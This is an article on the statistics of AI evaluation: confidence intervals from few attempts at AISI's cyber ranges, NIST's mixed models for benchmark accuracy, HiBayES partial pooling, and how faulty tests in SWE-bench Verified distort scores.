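The usual formula for error bars relies on a bell-curve approximation (the central limit theorem) that improves as the number of results grows but can be poor for ten. Ten attempts can produce only eleven different scores, and when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%, the scores cluster at that end, so a symmetric curve fits them badly. The formula also substitutes the observed rate for the unknown true one, which makes the error bar narrower when the observed rate is close to 0 or 100%.

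For example, a model with a true success rate of 95% will succeed in all ten attempts about 60% of the time. The usual formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. For this model, a "95%" interval from ten attempts therefore contains the true rate only about 40% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such failures happen. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They calculated the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals had a coverage of only 92.5%.

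With ten questions, the average coverage can be calculated directly and is about 77%. If every true accuracy is equally likely, so is every score from 0 to 10. Two of these eleven scores give an interval of zero width, so the interval misses the true accuracy in 18% of tests for this reason alone.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, had the same problem, because resampling ten identical results gives the same ten results. The problem was worse when questions came in groups. Clustered standard errors also had poor coverage in small samples, and the only method that worked at every sample size was a hierarchical Bayesian model, which has a separate success rate for each group. NIST uses this type of model to compare AI models across benchmarks.

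### Three better intervals

In the formulas below, *k* is the number of successes in *n* attempts, $\hat{p}$ is *k*/*n*, and *z* is 1.96.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate being considered:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

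It still relies on the bell curve, but it can't collapse to zero width or run past 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, used in the table above, avoids the bell curve altogether and is therefore called exact. Its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025$$

For 3 of 10, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is 6.7%. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time, which is 65%. (With no successes the lower limit is 0, and with no failures the upper limit is 100%.)

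The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior that treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After *k* successes, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution:

$$p \mid k \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k)$$

Cutting 2.5% off each end gives a 95% credible interval.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 42 of 43 | 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 1.6 to 58.4% | 93.2 to 102.2% | 0 to 0% |
| Wilson | 10.8 to 60.3% | 87.9 to 99.6% | 0 to 27.8% |
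| Clopper-Pearson | 6.7 to 65.2% | 87.7 to 99.9% | 0 to 30.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 10.9 to 61.0% | 88.0 to 99.4% | 0.2 to 28.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, because both had close to 95% coverage in the simulations, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary. The simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew accuracies from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When the researchers used narrower distributions instead, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but less so in larger ones.

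Clopper-Pearson has the advantage of at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. The Wilson interval's coverage is about right on average but can be poor at particular rates. If a model succeeds 1.7% of the time, a Wilson interval from ten attempts will contain that rate only 84% of the time. This matters in safety testing, where the events of interest are often rare.

### A score of 42 out of 43

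The same problem appears at the top of the scale. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the claims OpenAI made for that model, lists a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 research-level mathematics problems. This corresponds to 42 correct answers, or 97.67%, if OpenAI cut off the second decimal instead of rounding up. (41 out of 42 would also give 97.6%, and nearly the same interval.)

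The usual formula gives an upper limit of 102%. The exact interval runs from about 88% to 99.9%, so the data are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from one such problem in eight to one in a thousand. A model with a true success rate of 90% would get at least 42 of the 43 right about 6% of the time.

As with GPQA Diamond, the interval applies to the wider population of such problems, not to these 43. It also doesn't account for any error from faulty problems, which Epoch AI has found in FrontierMath.

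### Was the newer checkpoint better?

The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the first checkpoint in three of ten. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value for this gap without relying on the bell curve. If the checkpoints were equally capable, their nine successes would be scattered at random over the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to pick the nine successful attempts, and in 31,060 of them (18.5%) the first checkpoint gets three or fewer. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, so the p-value is 0.37. With the first checkpoint still at three, the newer one would have needed nine successes for a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold, since eight would have given 0.07.

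Ten attempts per checkpoint were unlikely to show whether the success rates differed. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would give a significant result only about one time in eight. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 50 attempts per checkpoint. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or about $4,250 per checkpoint for 50 attempts.

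The Bayesian calculation sounds far more favourable, giving a 90% probability, with uniform priors, that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result that explains much of the difference. Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with priors that are as unfavourable as possible to the observed gap. One prior assumes that the weaker scorer always succeeds, and the other assumes that the stronger scorer always fails. With those priors the probability drops to 81.5%, which is 100% minus the 18.5% above. Bowyer and colleagues also found in simulations that Fisher's test was too cautious, especially in small samples.

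The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It is probably better, but we can tell very little from the data about how much better.

The first model to finish The Last Ones did so in 3 of 10 attempts, which is not significantly better than Claude Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 (Fisher's test, p = 0.21), so being first is also weak evidence of greater capability. Kimi K3's 1 of 10 is significantly worse than the best result, 7 of 10 (p = 0.02), but the difference narrowly misses significance against 6 of 10 (p = 0.06).

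### Ten attempts at one network

All these intervals estimate how often a model would finish The Last Ones, a single network, if AISI kept repeating the test with the same tools and token limit. To estimate success rates on small, weakly defended company networks in general, AISI would need to test models on a sample of such networks, and it has only one.

Survey statisticians use the design effect to calculate what this costs. For *m* results from each source, the variance grows by a factor of

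$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *ρ* is the share of the variance that lies between sources. Here a source is a network. If *ρ* were 0.1, ten attempts at one network would be worth 10/1.9, or about five attempts at five different networks. If it were 0.5, they would be worth fewer than two, and no number of further attempts would bring the total above two.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this formula on real benchmarks. Scores on 100 school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Estimates of *ρ* were about 0.74 for these templates but only about 0.04 for the code repositories in SWE-bench Verified, so a value from one benchmark can't be assumed to hold for another. *ρ* also can't be estimated from a test whose problems all come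 from one source. When Qiu took 40 tasks from a single repository and resampled by repository, the intervals never contained the score on the full benchmark, because there was only one repository to draw from.

AISI leaves its ranges out of its estimates of long-term trends because it had only two. It describes comparisons between models on the ranges as weaker evidence than those on its larger set of short tasks. Results can depend on the range, as with the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones three times but could not finish Cooling Tower.

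By December 2026 AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in all 12 attempts, and that GPT-6 Astra finished it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. The exact confidence intervals for the success rates are 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. If the interrupted attempt counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's interval would start at 62%.

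In both sets of attempts, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. These intervals don't account for that flaw. The success rate from the intended starting position could be lower, and another hundred attempts with the same router would not have shown how much lower.

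### Counting steps

If evaluators record only whether a model finished the attack, failing at step 31 counts the same as failing at step 2. Counting the steps completed distinguishes the two. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview's first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In the July assessment, Kimi K3 averaged 17 and the strongest US models averaged 28.5.

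The 32 steps form a chain, so an attempt that stalls at step 11 also fails the next 21, whether or not the model could have done them. Ten attempts therefore shouldn't be treated as 320 independent results. If they were, Mythos Preview would have 220 successes, and the usual formula would give an average of 22 steps, plus or minus 1.6.

The sound approach is to treat each attempt as one observation, with a value from 0 to 32 steps. Three of Mythos Preview's attempts reached 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 for the overall average to be 22. The spread would be smallest if all seven had stopped at the same point, though it was probably larger. Even with the smallest spread, the 95% interval would be 22 steps plus or minus 5, which is three times as wide as the naive interval. The 320 results were therefore worth at most about 46 independent ones.

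AISI plots the range from the worst attempt to the best around each model's average. Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't get narrower with more attempts and can only widen or stay the same.

The average number of steps completed is also hard to interpret, because some steps are much harder than others. Going from 16 steps to 22 may mean passing six easy steps, or one hard step and then five easy ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same range by nine milestones, which are fewer and larger than the steps but just as dependent on each other. AISI points out that neither count shows whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

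### After no successes

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the probability of no successes in *n* independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at one-sided 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6's ten failed attempts at The Last Ones, this gives an upper bound of 26%. (The table's 31% is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% in each tail.) Claude Opus 4.5 had only five attempts with the full token limit, so its success rate could have been as high as 45%.

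For larger *n*, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at about 3/*n*. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 100 failures in a row, the rule gives 3%, almost the same as the exact 2.95%, but after ten it gives 30%, which is somewhat too high.

Turned round, the exact formula gives the number of attempts needed, with no successes among them, to bound a rate:

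$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_{\text{max}})}$$

| To show that the rate is below | Attempts without a success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An upper bound of 1% on the success rate requires 299 attempts if none succeed and 473 if one does. At $85 each, 299 full-length attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $25,000.

CAISI had a larger sample of failures on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. The upper bound on Kimi K3's success rate is 7%, so the gap is clear. But all 41 flaws were in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, so the bound applies only to V8 flaws and to the prompts and tools that the evaluators used. The model might still succeed with a better setup.

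## NIST's analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks

AISI could learn something about one network from ten attempts at it, but very little about networks in general. Benchmarks have the same limitation, because a model may do better or worse on the items in the test than on similar items outside it. In February 2026 NIST published a report on this difference, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report analyses 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in several languages). It also tests its methods on simulated results.

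### Two accuracies, two intervals

Suppose evaluators run a model *K* times on each of *n* items, and let $p_i$ be the model's probability of success on item *i*. In standard notation, benchmark accuracy *B* and generalized accuracy *G* are

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i \qquad\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[p]$$

*B* is the average over the items in the benchmark, and *G* is the average over the whole population of similar items, which statisticians call a superpopulation. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) had already modeled benchmarking this way, treating item difficulties as draws from an unknown distribution and the score as an estimate of its mean.

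The model's average score $\bar{s}$ estimates both quantities, but the two estimates have different errors. For *B*, the items stay the same in every repetition and only the model's luck varies. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of runs in which the model solved item *i*, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_B=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)}{K-1}}$$

For *G*, repeating the evaluation would also mean drawing new items, so Miller's formula gives the standard error $\text{SE}_G$ from the spread of the item averages $\hat{p}_i$.

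The usual formula uses one result per item. Its variance includes both differences in difficulty between items and chance variation in results on the same item. An interval for *G* should account for both, so the formula is valid there. For *B*, the items are fixed, so their differences in difficulty add no uncertainty. The formula includes those differences anyway, which makes the interval for *B* too wide.

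For example, imagine that models A and B each attempt the same 100 items ten times, with these results:

| Number of items | Model A's successes on each | Model B's successes on each |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 15 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The formulas give the following 95% intervals. For the gap in generalized accuracy, the calculation uses the difference between the models on each item.

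| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% ± 1.1 | 73% ± 8.1 |
| Model B | 67% ± 1.1 | 67% ± 8.6 |
| Gap | 6 points ± 1.6 | 6 points ± 8.3 |

Model A is clearly better on these 100 items, and another laboratory that reran them would almost certainly find the same, but it might not with 100 new items. A's lead comes from 18 items that only one of the models can solve, 12 for A and 6 for B, and 18 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 24% of the time.

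If the evaluators had run model A only once and it had scored 73%, the usual formula would have given ±8.7 points. But A is inconsistently right or wrong across runs on only 12 of the items, so about 95% of single-run scores would fall within 3.4 points of its benchmark accuracy. A hundred runs per item would cut the ±1.1 to about ±0.3 and leave the ±8.1 almost unchanged.

Evaluators can't calculate $\text{SE}_B$ from one run per item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, used three runs for this reason. Measuring the variation item by item also gives a more precise estimate than comparing the total scores of several runs. Wang simulated a test of 100 coin-flip questions with five runs each, and the estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions.

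### How wide the intervals were

Keller and colleagues compared three methods on GPQA Diamond. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, gives the order of the interval widths:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Averages of repeated runs | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
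| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest, but needs more assumptions |

The accuracy estimates themselves were similar under every method. NIST points out that some pairs of models, like the imaginary models A and B, may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Readers can therefore draw two different conclusions about the same pair from a leaderboard that doesn't specify which accuracy it reports.

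NIST lets evaluators choose which kind of accuracy to use, but considers generalized accuracy reasonable when they want to make broader claims about a model. Most evaluators want to make such claims, and some then use the wrong confidence interval. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing their confidence intervals only on variation between runs.

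### What the mixed model assumes

The third method is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Kuhn and Couch's regression, which adds the ease of a question to the strength of an AI model, has the same basic form. A simple GLMM also assumes a distribution for the items:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m+b_i \qquad\qquad b_i\sim\text{Normal}(0,\tau^2)$$

Here $p_{mi}$ is model *m*'s probability of success on item *i*, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, and $b_i$ is the item's easiness. The abilities are fixed effects, so the software estimates each one separately. The easiness values are random effects, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$. Messing (2026) explains this choice in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Evaluators want to generalize to other items, but they pick the models deliberately and rarely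 want to generalize to other models.

Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and $\tau$ is 2. On an item of average easiness, its log-odds of success are 1, a probability of 73%. On an item one standard deviation easier, the log-odds are 3 and the probability is 95%. On an item one standard deviation harder, the log-odds are −1 and the probability is 27%.

To fit the model, the software looks for the abilities and the $\tau$ that make the observed results most probable. If model *m* succeeded in $k_{mi}$ of *K* runs on item *i*, it maximizes

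$$L(\theta,\tau)=\prod_i\int\left[\prod_m p_{mi}^{\,k_{mi}}(1-p_{mi})^{K-k_{mi}}\right]f_\tau(b_i)\,db_i$$

The part in square brackets is proportional to the probability of all the models' results on one item, given that the item has easiness $b_i$. Because $b_i$ is unknown, the integral averages over its possible values, weighted by the bell curve $f_\tau$. The software then multiplies the averages for all the items. Once it has estimated the abilities and $\tau$, it can also estimate each item's easiness.

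Generalized accuracy is the average probability of success over the whole bell curve:

$$G_m=\int\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+b)}}\,f_\tau(b)\,db$$

The example model's average accuracy across items is about 65%, lower than its 73% chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly. This is because an item one standard deviation easier than average raises that chance by only 22 points, while an item one standard deviation harder lowers it by 46.

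The mixed model can give narrower intervals than simple averages because its assumptions add information. It assumes that item effects are the same for all the AI models, so each AI model's results help estimate how hard the items are for the others. It also assumes that these effects follow a bell curve in the population the items came from. If these assumptions are wrong, the interval may be too narrow or in the wrong place.

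Like Kuhn and Couch's simple regression, this mixed model assumes that one model's advantage over another, in log-odds, is the same on every item. The programming results of Vrdoljak and colleagues contradicted this assumption. Evaluators can test it by checking whether adding a term for each combination of model and item improves the predictions.

In the simple mixed model, the probability of success approaches zero on very hard items. This does not fit multiple-choice tests, where a language model that guesses among four options will be right 25% of the time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the standard remedy, a curve that levels off at the guessing rate.

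Evaluators can check the assumption that item effects follow a bell curve by plotting the estimated effects and looking for two humps or a long tail. They can also simulate results from the fitted statistical model and compare them with the real ones. If all the AI models failed the same 20 items in the real results but only about five in a typical simulation, something in the statistical model is wrong. NIST considers such checks useful for finding problems in a benchmark's design too.

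The simple mixed model is closely related to item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. The theory's simplest version, the Rasch model, also estimates only abilities and difficulties (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). Human exams usually have many more test-takers than questions, while AI benchmarks tend to have few models and many questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues simulated 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. They found that the classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and that the faster alternatives could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

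An ability estimate also differs from a score because it accounts for how hard the questions are. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on one, because that task's questions were harder. NIST uses a related method to combine benchmarks. In its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a 200-point increase in capability triples the odds of solving a task.

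NIST found that few AI evaluators use mixed models. A more recent paper, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), uses one and gives each prompt a random effect because the same prompts appeared under several test conditions.

### Hard questions and inconsistent answers

The item effects show which questions were hard for the models. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions.

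GPQA's writers had labelled their questions by difficulty, as "hard undergraduate", "hard graduate" or "expert", for example. These labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. The median estimated difficulty was about the same for all three groups, and the hard undergraduate questions varied the most. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because only AI models took the test. Either way, a rising score on GPQA Diamond doesn't show that models are moving up from undergraduate to expert questions.

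Difficulty estimates can also help evaluators find faulty questions. If nearly every strong model fails a question, it may be very hard or its answer key may be wrong, and an expert has to read it to find out which. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) used a more elaborate item model that also estimates whether a question contains enough information to answer it. Many questions in scientific benchmarks scored poorly on this measure, which suggests flaws in their design. Wang is sceptical of item-level methods when the models' answers vary a lot between runs, because the randomness makes it hard to tell whether a particular question is faulty.

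Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models' success varied more from question to question on the penguin task, while on the fallacies task they were more likely to get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next.

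This affects how evaluators should spend their budget. Suppose, as an invented example, that differences between questions account for three quarters of the total variance on one task and one quarter on another. Running each question ten times instead of once would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by 12% on the first task and by 43% on the second. Most of the budget for the first task should therefore go to new questions.

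The same approach works for other sources of variation. Messing's model has random effects for prompts as well as items, and treats agent harnesses as different prompts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes the language models that act as judges as a source of variation. If one judge favours a particular system, adding judges will reduce the resulting error, but adding items won't.

### Agents, few runs and partial pooling

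Data from agentic tests are often scarce, as with AISI's ranges. They also have several levels, because an agent makes several runs at each task and the tasks belong to subdomains of larger domains, such as coding. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, introduced a Bayesian framework and software package for such data. Its method is closely related to NIST's mixed model.

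HiBayES relies on partial pooling. For example, an agent might succeed in both of its runs at a task but average 60% over many similar tasks. The two runs alone give an estimate of 100%, which is too confident, while the average alone gives 60% and ignores the two successes. Partial pooling gives a value in between, which moves closer to the task's own result as the number of runs grows.

If the other tasks suggest that success rates follow a Beta(6, 4) distribution, which has a mean of 60% and the weight of ten runs, the estimate after *k* successes in *n* runs is

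$$\frac{6+k}{10+n}$$

This is 8/12, or 67%, for two successes in two runs, and 26/30, or 87%, for 20 successes in 20 runs. HiBayES instead works with log-odds and estimates the common distribution and the individual rates together.

Priors have more influence when there is little data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend mildly informative priors, and argue that stating them openly lets other researchers criticise them. Before fitting the model, evaluators should simulate results from the priors to check that those results are plausible. During fitting, the software draws thousands of possible parameter values in several independent sequences, called chains. The calculation has failed if the chains disagree and has probably worked if they agree, but even then the statistical model may be wrong.

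In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and HiBayES estimated its success rates at 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the items would be about 78%, because most were reasoning items. HiBayES instead put overall performance midway between the two domains, which is sensible if coding and reasoning should count equally. The prior for the spread between domains has 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but these two domains are about 1.8 apart. Data from two domains can only partly correct such a prior, so the interval for overall performance depends heavily on it.

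In the paper's most useful example, Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on GAIA, a set of 165 agentic tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs per task. They varied the reasoning effort setting for two of the models, o1 and o3-mini, and collected 11,650 results in total.

On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A binomial distribution with one success rate for all tasks can't produce this pattern. If the rate were 50%, ten runs would all have the same result only 0.2% of the time. A beta-binomial distribution gives each task *j* its own rate:

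$$k_j\sim\text{Binomial}(10,\,p_j) \qquad\qquad p_j\sim\text{Beta}(p\varphi,\;(1-p)\varphi)$$

The average rate is still *p*, but a small $\varphi$ pushes the individual rates towards 0 and 100%. With *p* at 50% and $\varphi$ at 1, all ten runs have the same result 35% of the time.

Luettgau and colleagues compared three statistical models using WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data and penalizes flexibility. A beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort scored better than two binomial models, one with reasoning effort and a null model without it. The researchers took this as evidence that reasoning effort matters, but the null model may have done poorly partly because it used a binomial distribution. The estimated effects are better evidence. More effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks. For o1 on hard tasks,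 the interval for the effect included zero, so it is unclear whether effort made a difference.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as performing equally well if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unreliable when data are scarce. Claude Mythos Preview's first checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so their intervals are identical and they count as equivalent under the rule. But each interval runs from 11% to 61%, and the true rates could easily differ by 30 percentage points. A better method is to calculate the probability that the difference between the true rates is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

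### A random sample of what?

The formula for $\text{SE}_G$ and the mixed model both treat a benchmark's items as a random sample from a superpopulation, which is an idealisation for GPQA Diamond and many other benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks. They found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items are easy to get.

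This objection is older than language models. *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) cites the statisticians Berk and Freedman, who pointed out that a superpopulation is defined circularly, as the population the data would have come from if they had been a random sample. *Inferencing into the void* (2018), a comment on experiments in software engineering, adds that the quality of a sample is hard to judge when nobody has defined the population.

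Evaluators could avoid the problem by reporting only benchmark accuracy, which needs no superpopulation, but the result would then apply only to the items in the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) quotes the test theorist Kane, who argued that almost all interpretations of test scores generalize beyond what the testers observed. Wang defends including the choice of questions in the error because most people who read a score care about the underlying ability.

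Despite this objection, the interval still shows roughly how much the score might have changed if the same writers had produced another set of questions with the same filter. It does not account for the difference between those questions and the ones a user would ask, so an interval for generalized accuracy is best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty about a broader claim.

Even this reading assumes that the items are independent. Jo and Wilson point out that a benchmark usually has one wording per question, and that the same people or process produced them all. If a model does well with that style, its score will be too high on every item, and the interval won't reflect this. Testing several wordings of each question helps, although nobody knows the true distribution of wordings.

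Evaluators can also collect evidence that a benchmark is representative. *Inferencing into the void* quotes a recommendation from a task force on statistical inference to compare a convenience sample with a defined population on many characteristics. For a programming benchmark, the characteristics could include the languages, project sizes and how long the tasks take people.

The most reliable solution is to draw a real random sample. A company that wants a model to answer customer emails could test it on 300 emails drawn at random from the past year's archive. The superpopulation would then be a real set of emails, the archive itself, and the interval would apply to all of it, though not necessarily to next year's emails.

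## Faulty questions and tests in SWE-bench

Even a random sample of tasks gives a wrong score if the marking is wrong. Programming benchmarks are prone to this because software marks the answers, usually without anyone reading them. A well-documented example is SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real faults in 12 open-source Python projects.

Each item in SWE-bench comes from a software project on GitHub, a site that hosts code. It consists of a user's report of a fault, the code as it stood at the time, and the tests that the project's developers added when they fixed the fault. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that there are two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, to check that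 the change hasn't broken anything else. A fix counts only if it passes both sets.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can fail them even if it works. One task is based on a report that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a setting called `copy`. To pass the hidden test, a fix must produce a warning in the exact words that the developers chose in a later discussion. A model cannot see that discussion and would almost never produce those words.

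### How OpenAI screened the items in 2024

OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such items. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench items, with three developers rating each item from 0 to 3 for how vague the report was and how likely the tests were to fail valid solutions. OpenAI excluded any item that received even one rating of 2 or 3, along with items in which the developers noticed other major problems. This removed 68.3% of the items and left about 540. To build the 500-item SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as possible and drew the rest at random.

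GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the Verified set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the screening removed impossible items and not just hard ones.

Some faulty items remained. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the items had errors, which Epoch AI then described as relatively low. Some tests also fail for technical reasons, such as needing network access. Epoch AI leaves out 16 such items, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 items and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

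### The 138 items that o3 often failed

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the items were responsible for this small gain. It examined the 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team checked every problem they reported.

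They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the issue report didn't mention. One item from the code checker pylint involves adding support for Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so if a working solution uses any other name, the import fails before the solution can be tested.

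In 26 items, the tests checked for things the model had no reason to do. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three faults in one function at once. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. The other seven items had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately checked the items most likely to be faulty. Items whose tests reject correct solutions are usually among those that models often fail. OpenAI's o3 model consistently solved 362 of the 500 items, which would be very hard if most of those 362 had tests like pylint's.

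If the engineers' judgments were right, at least 82 of the 500 items (16.4%) are faulty. The true number could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 items. Some of those may have narrow tests that o3 passed because it happened to choose the right name. Others may have tests that wrong fixes can pass, and reviewing failed items is a poor way to find those. OpenAI ran both rounds of review, and its account mentions no outside check.

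### How marking errors change a score

Let *p* be the share of faults that a model really fixes. The false-rejection rate *a* is the share of correct fixes that fail the tests, and the false-acceptance rate *b* is the share of wrong fixes that pass. Correct fixes contribute *p*(1−*a*) to the score and wrong ones contribute (1−*p*)*b*, so the expected score is

$$q = p(1-a)+(1-p)b$$

Suppose a model correctly fixes 95% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, 16.4% of its correct fixes fail the tests, and 5% of its wrong fixes pass. Its expected score is 0.95 × 0.836 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 79.7%. The standard 95% confidence interval for 500 items runs from 76% to 83%, entirely below the true rate of 95%. As with the faulty answer key in the chemistry example, adding items of the same quality would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true rate. The best real score before the audit was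 80.9%, so faulty tests alone could have produced the slowdown OpenAI noticed.

The 5% false-acceptance rate is invented, and the real rate is hard to determine. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, covering 95 of the 500 items. They would have rejected many of these fixes. But a maintainer can reject a fix that works, for instance because the code is untidy, so the share they rejected isn't a false-acceptance rate.

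If two models have the same error rates, the expected gap between their scores is

$$q_A-q_B=(1-a-b)(p_A-p_B)$$

With the rates above, a real gap of 10 points becomes a measured gap of 7.9. The better model still scores higher on average, but evaluators need about 60% more items to detect its lead.

The ranking can reverse if the error rates differ between models. Imagine that model B learned the names the tests expect during training and model A did not:

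| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults really fixed | 80% | 75% |
| Correct fixes that fail the tests | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong fixes that pass | 5% | 5% |
| Expected score | 65% | 72.5% |

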